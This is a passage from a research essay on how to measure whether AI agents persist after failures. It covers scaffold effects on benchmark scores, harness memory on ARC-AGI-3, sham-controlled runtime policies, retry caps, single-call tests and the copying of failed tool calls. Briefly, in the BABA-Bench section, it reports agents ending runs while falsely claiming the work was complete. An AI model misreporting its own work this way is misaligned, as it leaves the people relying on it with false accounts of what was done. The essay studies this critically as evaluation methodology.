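Dan and colleagues ran three models with publicly available weights in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a corrected version of a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Each task requires a change to a real software project, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line and kills any command that runs for more than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. All nine combinations of model and scaffold attempted the same 642 tasks, with 50 minutes per task and no limit on turns.

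| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 31.7 per cent of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65 per cent, the scaffold 0.29 per cent and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36 per cent. The remaining 65.0 per cent was unexplained. Dan and colleagues counted only one run per task for each combination of model and scaffold, so the unexplained part includes both chance and any tendency of a scaffold to help on particular tasks. Repeated runs would have let them separate the two.

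The shares for the model and the scaffold are small partly because they refer to single runs, which can only pass or fail and therefore vary a great deal. Across the nine average scores in the table, the model accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance, the scaffold for 9 per cent and their interaction for 11 per cent. The model's share is still about nine times the scaffold's. Inkling's solve rate was 7.5 percentage points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, a difference that the scaffold's 0.3 per cent share of the variance in single runs can obscure.

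### Much larger gaps on a leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives nearly the opposite impression. Kapoor and colleagues built it to compare agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions. They ran one of these, a set of 50 programming tasks called SWE-bench Verified Mini, with both SWE-Agent, a scaffold for editing software projects, and HAL Generalist, a scaffold for many kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing from SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 per cent and GPT-5's from 46 to 12 per cent. The score of o4-mini fell by about 48 points.

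These are among the largest gaps on the leaderboard. Its page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, also lists Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort at 54 per cent in one entry and 46 per cent in another. Most entries come from a single run. Claude Opus 4.1 without the high-effort setting is one of the few agents with two runs, which scored 54 and 68 per cent. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of eight points, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a gap of 34.

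Both sets of results can be right. They differ partly because one is given in shares of variance and the other in points. If the leaderboard results for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o4-mini (50 and 2 per cent at high effort) are converted to shares of variance for single runs, as Dan and colleagues calculate them, the scaffold explains about 16 per cent and the model about 5 per cent. So even in the same units, the scaffold mattered much more on the leaderboard, at least for these three models.

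Much of the remaining contrast probably comes from the choice of scaffolds, since shares of variance depend on it. Dan and colleagues used three scaffolds that all work well for programming, while the leaderboard compares a specialised scaffold with a general one. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also solved nearly every task, so no scaffold could have improved their scores by much.

Weaker models may also depend more on the scaffold. Inkling was the weakest of the three models in Dan and colleagues' experiment and varied the most across scaffolds. Wang and Huang found a far larger effect with a Gemma model of about two billion parameters, which scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. These experiments used different tasks as well as different models, so they don't establish a trend.

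Some of the leaderboard's gaps may come from software faults. OpenAI's o3 has one entry at 46 per cent and another at 0 per cent, and GPT-4.1 has entries at 44 and 2 per cent. A capable model may solve nothing in one scaffold because the two don't work together, for example if the scaffold cannot read the model's tool calls. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently. They also had to repair several scaffolds that broke when OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini. They have released the logs of all their runs, so other researchers could check whether such faults caused the lowest scores.

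### Success is not persistence

All the scores in these two comparisons measure success. An agent can succeed on its first attempt without persisting, or keep trying for an hour and fail. So a scaffold that explains 0.3 per cent of the variance in success could still explain a large share of the variance in persistence.

Dan and colleagues also found that, for each model and scaffold, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run. They conclude that the failing agents kept going. That is plausible, but the solved and failed runs were on different tasks, and agents take longer on harder tasks and fail them more often. The failed runs may be longer only for that reason. Comparing solved and failed runs of the same task would avoid this problem, but it would require running each model and scaffold on each task several times.

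Changing the scaffold affected Kimi K3's token use much more than its success rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but its success rates were only 1.5 points apart. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds. The doubling for Kimi K3 is weak evidence about persistence. Because mini-swe-agent kills slow commands, agents ran longer jobs in the background and spent part of their time waiting for them. Repeated checks on an unfinished job can look like retries in a log.

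Cost is no better as a measure of persistence. On the leaderboard, GPT-5 cost 163 dollars in the entry that scored 46 per cent and 58 dollars in the entry that scored 12 per cent, as one would expect if the second agent had stopped earlier. But o3 cost 586 dollars in an entry that solved no tasks, about 100 dollars more than in its entry that scored 46 per cent.

Wang and Huang's records of early stopping are closer to a measure of persistence. With the two-billion-parameter model, 53 of the 54 runs in the other three scaffolds ended within two minutes, although the time budget allowed at least ninety. Thirty-one of the 54 scored zero, and Wang and Huang conclude that the agents mostly abandoned the tasks or never attempted them. A score of zero with almost all the time left is good evidence that an agent stopped too soon, but not that it met an obstacle and gave up, since some of these agents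 may have believed they had finished.

A direct test would combine the crossed design with a planted fault. The researcher would run every model in every scaffold with the same failed download, and record whether the model next repeated the command, tried another route or stopped. The analysis of variance would be the same as for success, but with persistence as the outcome.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

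ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which has the same minimal interface for every company's models. Between moves, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

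| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at the highest level to 80.5 points at the low level. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter harness, where nearly all scores are close to the maximum.

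OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar comparison with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The higher score includes both changes, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

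The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how far the player gets and how few actions it needs, so they also measure success. Memory could increase persistence by letting an agent return to its plan after a setback, or reduce it by giving the agent less reason to retry moves that failed. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Better memory may only have spared the model from working out the rules afresh at every move, so the drop in tokens does not necessarily mean that the agent became less persistent.

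### Sham controls

Removing a scaffold message that interrupts an agent takes away both the extra turn and the added text, so this ablation cannot show which of them mattered. A sham message can separate the two effects, much as a placebo separates a drug's effect from the effect of being treated. It arrives at the same moments as the real message but omits its specific advice.

Agarwal and Jain used a sham to test "runtime policies", which are mostly short instructions that the scaffold inserts when an agent reaches a state that has led to failure before. For example, an agent may start a server that will shut down when the agent's session ends. If the agent then tries to stop, the scaffold gives it another turn, with an instruction to restart the server in a separate session and test it with a later command. Agarwal and Jain call this policy "service persistence", meaning that the server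 keeps running rather than that the agent keeps trying.

They ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 14 tasks that the policies covered, twice in each of five arms, and randomised the order of the arms. They also recorded whether the agent did what the relevant policy was meant to make it do, such as restart the server and then test it.

| Arm | Runs that passed | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Real policies | 17 of 28 (61%) | 22 of 24 |
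| No policies | 11 of 28 (39%) | 11 of 24 |
| Sham with matched timing | 10 of 28 (36%) | 13 of 24 |
| General instruction to verify | 11 of 28 (39%) | 14 of 24 |
| General instruction to reconsider | 12 of 28 (43%) | 12 of 24 |

The sham interrupted 26 of its 28 runs and the real policies interrupted 25, so agents in both arms had almost the same number of opportunities to reconsider. Success was 25 points higher with the real policies than with the sham, which estimates the effect of the policies' content. Success was 3.6 points lower with the sham than with no policies, which estimates the effect of interruption alone and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the sham, Agarwal and Jain would have known that the policies raised success by 21 points, but could not have separated these two effects.

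With only 14 tasks, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main comparison runs from 7.1 to 46.4 points. Agarwal and Jain also tested the result by randomly reversing the sign of each task's difference 100,000 times and counting how often the average was at least as far from zero as the real one. The resulting p-value was 0.061, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tasks came from the collection they had used to develop the policies, so the trial does not show that the policies would work on new tasks. Both co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs the policies, and they declare a financial interest in it. In their favour, they fixed the policies, the tasks and the main comparison before the trial began.

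The researchers also had to repeat most of the second round because their access to the model was limited. In that round, nearly all the runs with real policies and all the sham runs come from the same repeat, while most of the runs without policies come from the original attempt. The runs with real policies are therefore better matched to the sham runs than to the runs without policies.

The trial measured success, and a trial of persistence would have to treat the sham message differently. When a sham message blocks an attempt to stop, the run continues even if the model would have ended it, so even an empty message would make the agent look more persistent than one left alone. To measure the effect of the words, the researcher should compare the real message with the sham and count only what the agent does with the forced turn. If the agent just repeats that it has finished, it has not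 persisted.

In a separate comparison on all 87 tasks, Agarwal and Jain counted how often agents gave up. With policies, the number fell from 61 to 54 for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 58 to 41 for Terra and from 36 to 25 for Sol, out of 174 runs in each condition. These falls may not reflect greater persistence, because a run that passes does not count as giving up. Terra's fall of 17 is fully accounted for by 11 more passes and 6 more timeouts, crashes and other failures. The agents may have stopped as readily as before, but with more of the work done. The comparison had no sham, and the runs with and without policies took place on different dates.

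### Models trained with their scaffolds

The main objection to stripping a scaffold is that a model may have learned to work with it. OpenAI raises this objection about ARC-AGI-3. It trains its models to reason privately before they act and to keep that reasoning in the conversation, but the official harness discarded it after every move. Guo and colleagues describe a broader trend in which developers train planning, checking and error recovery into a model's weights, often by letting the model practise in interactive environments.

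Suppose a model learned to recover from failures while its scaffold kept a written plan in the input. Removing the plan takes away useful information, but it also gives the model an input unlike those in its training. If the agent now stops after the first failure, a researcher may conclude that the scaffold produced the persistence. Yet the model might still persist in any scaffold that resembles the one used in training, in which case much of the persistence comes from its weights. An unfamiliar input might also make a model repeat itself, which a researcher could mistake for persistence. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol spend a long time on each move in the official harness, apparently because it had to interpret the game again every time.

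OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the same settings as its own products. It has a commercial reason to recommend this, since the settings belong to a programming interface it sells and they raised its score. But the objection applies to any company's models.

ARC Prize responded by reporting results from both harnesses, because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

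To see whether an agent's persistence depends on its scaffold, a researcher can test each model in its native scaffold, the one its developer built or trained it for, and in a minimal one. If the agent persists equally in both, the native scaffold's special features aren't necessary for persistence, although something both scaffolds share, such as a loop that rarely ends, might still be. If the agent persists only in the minimal scaffold, the native one probably contains something that helps it stop, such as a tool for asking a human.

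If a model persists only in its native scaffold, the scaffold may be causing the persistence, or the model may depend on familiar conditions. Running a second model that was not trained with that scaffold helps separate these explanations. If the second model also becomes persistent there, the scaffold probably has that effect on models in general. If it does not, the persistence may depend on the match between the first model and its scaffold, or the second model may simply be less capable.

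Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9 per cent in a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, the coding agent made by the model's developer, Anthropic. Claude Code may be the better scaffold for any model, or it may suit Claude in particular, and testing one model in two scaffolds cannot show which.

A researcher can also test for unfamiliarity directly by changing how a part looks without changing what it does, for example by renaming a tool or rewording a standing instruction. If renaming a tool reduces persistence as much as removing it, unfamiliarity alone could explain the ablation result. The new name should be as informative as the old one. Toh and colleagues' experiment used meaningless names, which also deprived the model of information about what the tools did.

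## Capping retries and testing single model calls

Researchers can limit the scaffold's influence more simply by capping the number of attempts. They can also remove the loop by giving the model one input that ends in a failure and recording only its next output. Both methods require few resources, but their results are easy to misread.

### Succeeding without determination

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

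1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task in one attempt, a script that starts it afresh five times has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving the task at least once, even though nothing in the system learns from failure and the model never chooses to continue.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If a model succeeds with probability 0.4 on half its tasks and never on the other half, its average is still 0.2, but it solves only 46 per cent of the tasks when given five attempts at each.

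It also assumes that one attempt does not affect the next, which may be false when the attempts share a conversation. *Why Retrying Fails* uses one success rate for the first attempt and a lower rate for later attempts made while an earlier failure is still in the context. If the first rate is 0.2 and the later rate is 0.1, at least one of five attempts succeeds 48 per cent of the time, and the agent needs ten attempts to reach 67 per cent.

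*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result that either departure from the formula could explain. When GPT-4 edited code in the SWE-agent scaffold, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. The failure may have made the next attempt more likely to fail, or the edits that failed may have been harder to begin with. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the model the same edit with and without the failure in its history.

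### Learning from failure against plain retrying

An agent that keeps trying might do better than the formula predicts if it learns from its failures. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of learning from failure with a baseline they call memory-free retry, in which the environment resets after a failed trial and the model starts again with no record of what went wrong. Every method shared the same first trial, got at most six trials per task, and had the same limit on actions per trial.

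In Reflexion, the model writes a comment on each failed trial, and the next trial starts with all the comments so far. The other two methods are adapted versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a single sheet of advice after each failure, and ACE, which only adds entries to a playbook. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six trials on MiniWoB, a set of short computer-control tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

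| Tasks and model | Retry without memory | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | ACE (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
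| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% | 39.0% | 45.0% |

Each method beat plain retrying in some rows and lost to it in others. With only 100 shopping goals, many but not all of the differences could be due to chance. Reflexion scored 16 points above plain retrying with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 25 points). Dynamic Cheatsheet scored below plain retrying with GLM-4.7-FlashX on both sets of tasks, and both intervals exclude zero. Bai and colleagues also propose a method in which a language model divides the remaining trials among several possible approaches. It scored above plain retrying in all six rows, although the two intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero.

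Notes about a failure, even when meant to help, can make an agent less likely to try another approach because they can keep it fixed on one explanation of what went wrong. In one pair of WebShop runs, the agent with Reflexion failed all six trials, while the agent without memory happened to try a different product and succeeded on its second trial.

None of these success rates measures the model's disposition to continue, because the harness started each new trial. Retrying without memory still helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 of 640 MiniWoB cases on the first trial and solved 76 of them in five more trials. But the formula, which assumes independent attempts at equally hard tasks, overestimates the gain. Given the first-trial success rate of 75 per cent, it predicts that six trials would solve more than 99.9 per cent of cases. The actual figure was 87.3 per cent, presumably because some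 tasks were much harder for this model than others.

### A cap hides the most persistent runs

On an impossible task, success cannot end the run, so the number of attempts depends only on when the agent stops and when the scaffold stops it. Let h be the probability that the agent stops after any given failure. It makes a kth attempt only if it continued after each of the k − 1 earlier failures, which has probability (1 − h)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities for every k gives an average of 1/h attempts. If the scaffold allows at most c attempts, the sum ends at c and the average becomes

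(1 − (1 − h)ᶜ) / h.

| Cap on attempts | Average attempts if h = 0.1 | Average attempts if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Without a cap, the first model makes three times as many attempts as the second. With a cap of five, it makes about one and a half times as many. The cap ends the longest runs early without changing either model's tendency to keep trying.

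When a run reaches a cap of five attempts, the researcher learns only that the agent would have made at least five. Statisticians call this censoring. Recording the run as exactly five understates the agent's persistence. Leaving out the capped runs is worse, because the remaining runs average 2.4 and 2.1 attempts, which makes the two models look almost the same.

A researcher can avoid the problem by estimating h instead of the average number of attempts:

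estimated h = (times the agent stopped) / (failures after which it could have stopped or continued).

The failure that triggers the cap is left out of the estimate of h because the agent can't choose whether to stop or retry after it. In 1,000 runs with h = 0.1 and a cap of five, the agent faces about 3,439 choices and stops at about 344 of them, which gives an estimate of 0.10. In 1,000 runs with h = 0.3 and the same cap, it faces 2,533 choices and stops at about 760, which gives 0.30. A cap of fifty would give the same estimates, with more data about long runs.

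All this assumes that the stopping rate h stays constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the same assumption about the rate at which agents fail. If the risk of failure is the same throughout a task, the longest task that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third as long as the one it completes half the time. Similarly, if the stopping rate is constant and 60 per cent of runs continue past the third failure, 36 per cent should continue past the sixth.

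If the prediction fails, the researcher can estimate a separate rate for each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that could end an episode at any of 20 steps, treating those that never did as censored. Its model is

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ,

where αₜ is a baseline for step t, X records the model and the experimental condition, and β holds their effects. The paper also reports the average number of steps up to the 20-step limit, known as the restricted mean survival time. The capped averages in the table above are restricted means too. They allow a fair comparison of two models under the same cap, provided that nobody takes them to describe what would happen beyond it.

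The stopping rate across runs can fall with each failure even if no agent becomes more committed. Suppose the agent stops after each failure with probability 0.5 in half of the runs, perhaps because the error message is blunt, and with probability 0.1 in the other half. The combined rate is 0.30 after the first failure, 0.24 after the second and 0.19 after the third, because the runs with the higher rate end sooner and leave a growing share of runs with the lower rate.

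Chen and colleagues capped runs at 80 steps because 98.5 per cent of runs with no fault or a recoverable one finished within that limit. The cap cut off many of the runs that needed outside help, so the average number of calls after the evidence was complete understates the agents' persistence. Dividing that average by the share of runs that the agents ended themselves gives roughly one voluntary stop per 59 calls in the basic set-up, and one per 19 with the tool for handing the problem to a human. The tool therefore raised the estimated stopping rate by a factor of 3.1, although it reduced the average number of calls by a factor of only 2.2. These rates are crude because they pool eight models that behave very differently, but they suggest that the cap hid part of the tool's effect.

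A cap can also hide much more of one model's persistence than another's. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act as advocates for patients, Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached the limit of 150 actions in its 87 incomplete runs, whereas Inkling used all 150 in 54 per cent of its runs. Raising the limit would barely change Gemini's results but could change Inkling's a great deal. Across all models, the agent itself ended 71 per cent of the 1,053 incomplete runs. In many of these, it wrongly reported that the case was complete, so an agent that ends a run early has not always decided to give up.

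### A real option to stop

The stopping rate can't measure a model's own tendency to give up if the prompt rules out giving up. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, offers the model four actions: call a tool, retry, fall back on another tool, or finish. Under the prompt's rules, the model must retry or use another tool after a failure, with at most one unguided retry per failed tool, and may finish only when the tool outputs are sufficient. These rules suit a test of recovery, but a model that obeyed them would never give up, whatever its weights would otherwise incline it to do.

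Giving an agent a way to stop may not be enough to make it stop. Chen and colleagues' agents could always end a run honestly, but on average they stopped sooner when they also had a tool for handing over to a human, which described leaving a task unfinished as acceptable. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so its behaviour hardly changed. A few agents also handed over tasks that would have recovered. To catch this, the benchmark includes faults that clear on a retry, such as a version-control command that fails only once. A study of persistence needs both recoverable and impossible tasks, since a model that stops at the first error would look sensible on the impossible ones.

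Telling the agent about the cap can change its behaviour. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a question and a search tool that the researchers could make fail without an error message. The agent had eight actions, one of which was to stop searching and answer. The basic prompt mentioned neither the limit nor any penalty for leaving a question unanswered, so continuing was not obviously wrong. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

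When the prompt stated the limit and showed a counter, models with seven or eight billion parameters answered, but mostly on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made roughly twice as many tool calls to a failing source without getting more answers right. An announced cap therefore sets when the agent stops, whereas a hidden cap only censors the run. Researchers who want to measure the stopping rate should keep the cap out of the prompt, or vary it and check whether the rate changes.

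The experiment also shows why a rising stopping rate need not be a response to failure. Failures accumulate over time, so an agent that stops at a fixed time will appear to react to them. Zhang and colleagues controlled for time by comparing decisions at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that responds to accumulating failure should stop more often in the first group, but all four open models stopped less often in it, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from agents answering once they have useful evidence, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of useful evidence from that of accumulating failure. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result lowered the probability of answering by only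 0.01 to 0.02.

### Finding another route

An agent may fail to reroute because it gives up or because it cannot find an alternative. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an alternative always exists. Each of its 830 questions about databases has at least two solutions, which use different functions from a library of 4,450. When the agent calls a function from one solution, the benchmark can disable that function and return a message telling the agent to try a different one. The agent then has to search the library for another solution.

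| Model | Accuracy without disabled functions | Accuracy with disabled functions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its accuracy, but much of the difficulty lay in finding a backup function, so the losses do not show that the agents were unwilling to continue. In 53 to 66 per cent of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues put the necessary functions directly into the prompt, without irrelevant ones, disabling a function reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy only slightly.

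In a further test, the agents had only functions that could not solve the question. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up before its turns ran out, whereas Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. The two models had almost the same accuracy in the ordinary tests, so this difference was not visible there. Because they worked in the same scaffold on the same questions, the difference probably comes from the weights, at least in this scaffold. These are older models, however, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones give up.

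Agents do not always use an alternative they have been told about. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a backup search tool and suggested in the prompt that they use it if the main search was not useful. When the main search failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49 per cent of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 17 per cent. The agents did not have to find the backup tool, so search skill cannot explain this difference.

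### Testing one decision at a time

In a single-call test, the researcher saves the exact input a model would receive after a failure, gives it to each model and records the next output without carrying out any action in it. Because the history is held fixed, the test measures the controlled direct effect of changing the model. *RetryBench* tested models this way with its questions about what to do after a timeout.

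The researcher then draws many outputs from the same input and sorts them into four groups. In the package example, the model should be able to repeat the failed install command, switch to a mirror, ask the user for network access, or stop. If 30 of 100 outputs repeat the command, the repetition rate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.046. More draws make this estimate more precise, but only for that one history. To learn about failures in general, the researcher needs many decision points.

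Comparing the result with the result from a control input shows how the failure affected the model's output. The control might end just before the failed call, or contain the same call with a success message. A model that outputs the same command equally often with and without the failure is not responding to the failure.

Testing a single model call removes the loop, the automatic retries and the "continue" messages, but the input still includes the scaffold's standing instructions, tool descriptions and error format. The form of the request can also affect how often a model repeats calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that choose one call at a time with agents that plan a whole sequence. On two sets of questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated at least one call with identical arguments in 30 to 45 per cent of task instances when it chose one call at a time, and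 in 1.9 and 5.9 per cent when it planned the whole sequence. A low repetition rate under one scaffold's prompt may therefore not carry over to another's.

Researchers can also pick out comparable decisions from full runs, as Toh and colleagues did with random timeouts. The timeouts did not count against the agent's action budget, so the agent could repeat the call without penalty. It could also skip a task or end the episode.

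| Model | Repeated the call immediately | Repeated it at any later point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% |

Toh and colleagues interpret the smaller models' low retry rates as a failure to tell random noise from a real error. That is plausible, but the models did not face identical decisions. The tools had meaningless names, and a model that had not yet worked out what a tool did had less reason to call it again. Giving every model the same history up to the timeout would remove this alternative explanation.

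The difference between the columns also matters for single-call tests. GPT-OSS 20B never repeated a call immediately, but it repeated about a fifth of its calls later. A test that recorded only the next output would have shown a repetition rate of zero.

A timeout was harder to interpret when the tools' names also changed between tasks and some tasks had a time limit. Toh and colleagues report that retrying declined in most models in this setting, but among the 15 models without added memory, the share of calls eventually repeated fell for only eight and rose for seven.

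### Repetition as copying

An agent may repeat a failed call as a side effect of how language models continue text, rather than because it has decided to try again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this with six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan introduced typical mistakes into correct tool calls, such as a missing argument or a wrong tool name. He then measured the probability the model assigned to each faulty call before and after adding that call and its error message to the history.

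After the error message, the failed call became more likely in all six models, although one would expect it to become less likely. Its average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan also checked greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. It reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases after the failure and in none before it.

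The record of a failure contains both the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement. Let C be the input before the attempt and a the failed call. The change in the log-probability of a is then the sum of two parts:

copying = log P(a | C, a, neutral reply) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C, a, error) − log P(a | C, a, neutral reply).

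Copying accounted for 83 per cent of the total effect. In the office test, the meaning of the error made repeating the call slightly more likely, perhaps because the error message named the tool and its arguments again. In a second test, where the models repaired short programs, it made repetition slightly less likely, but copying had a far stronger effect there too. Replacing the error with a false report of success also changed little. The call becomes more likely whether it is recorded as a failure or a success, so this kind of repetition is not a response to failure.

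Recording a failed call made the correct call more likely too, but it raised the probability of repeating the failed call much more, so a general increase in similar calls does not fully explain the effect. Further failures strengthened the effect, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of repeating one.

The 19 per cent figure is an average over very different models. The three SmolLM2 models reproduced the failed call in 43, 41 and 27 per cent of cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in 3 per cent, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. The figure of zero before the failure is partly due to the design, because the models had not chosen these calls themselves. In a real run, the model generates the call that fails, so that call was already probable before the failure.

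Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks, and 31 per cent of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the scaffold deleted each failed step from the history, the share rose to 80 per cent. With greedy decoding, identical inputs produce identical outputs, so deleting the record of a mistake led the model to repeat it. The formula for independent attempts does not apply here, because five fresh starts from the same input would all produce the same result.

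It is unclear how far these results extend to the much larger models in current agents. Within each family, the larger model showed a weaker effect. A line fitted through all six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Gemini-3-Flash's repeated calls show that a much larger model can have the same symptom, but they don't show that copying causes it. Someone with access to a large model's token probabilities could run the same comparison with little compute.

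### What a single call cannot show

A single-call test measures how often a model continues at one step, and multiplying that rate across steps can give a poor estimate for a whole run. A model that continues after 90 per cent of first failures would continue past ten failures in 35 per cent of runs if the same rate applied to its later decisions. But by the tenth failure the input contains nine more failed attempts, and Gumaan's results suggest that repeated failures can make some models more likely to repeat themselves. Measuring the persistence rate at the tenth failure therefore requires inputs that contain ten failures.

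A loop can also do things that the model inside it cannot do in one call. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for the problem of deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links. In its example, the model only answers whether a link runs from one given point to another, which requires looking up one entry in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about further links until it finds the destination or has no links left to check. It needs at most N² calls for a network of N points. The agent tries another route after every dead end, although the model only looks up links.

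The theorem covers transformers, the usual architecture of language models, that have to solve the whole problem by themselves. The model has a fixed number of layers, its size grows only polynomially with the input, and its written reasoning is no longer than a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input's length. Standard results show that a shallow circuit, one whose depth does not grow with the input, can simulate such a model. The short reasoning adds little because there are few enough possible texts for a circuit to check them all in parallel. The route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, so if shallow circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in that class. Most complexity theorists think they can't, but nobody has proved it. If those theorists are right, no model of this kind solves every case of the route problem.

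Gai and colleagues also tried to train models to work without the scaffold. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems when a scaffold combined the results of 85 calls. A copy trained on transcripts of such runs to do the work in a single pass levelled off at about 36 per cent. Using a four-billion-parameter model instead closed the gap. On long arithmetic expressions, a small model matched its scaffold once its training covered at least 19 of the 20 reasoning steps.

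The theorem does not cover models that reason at length before acting. It also limits only what a model can compute, so a single call can still reveal a tendency to retry after a particular failure. But an agent may search systematically even if single outputs show no sign of it. The scaffold may store the list of untried routes, and the model may only have to determine whether the next one is open.

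## Replaying an episode from a saved state

A single-call test shows only what a model outputs next after a failure. To see what the agent goes on to do, a researcher can save an episode at a chosen step and run it from there many times, changing one thing in some of the runs. Researchers call this counterfactual replay.

### Saving, restoring and continuing

In the package example, the agent built the package from source after the mirror failed. A researcher could investigate why as follows.

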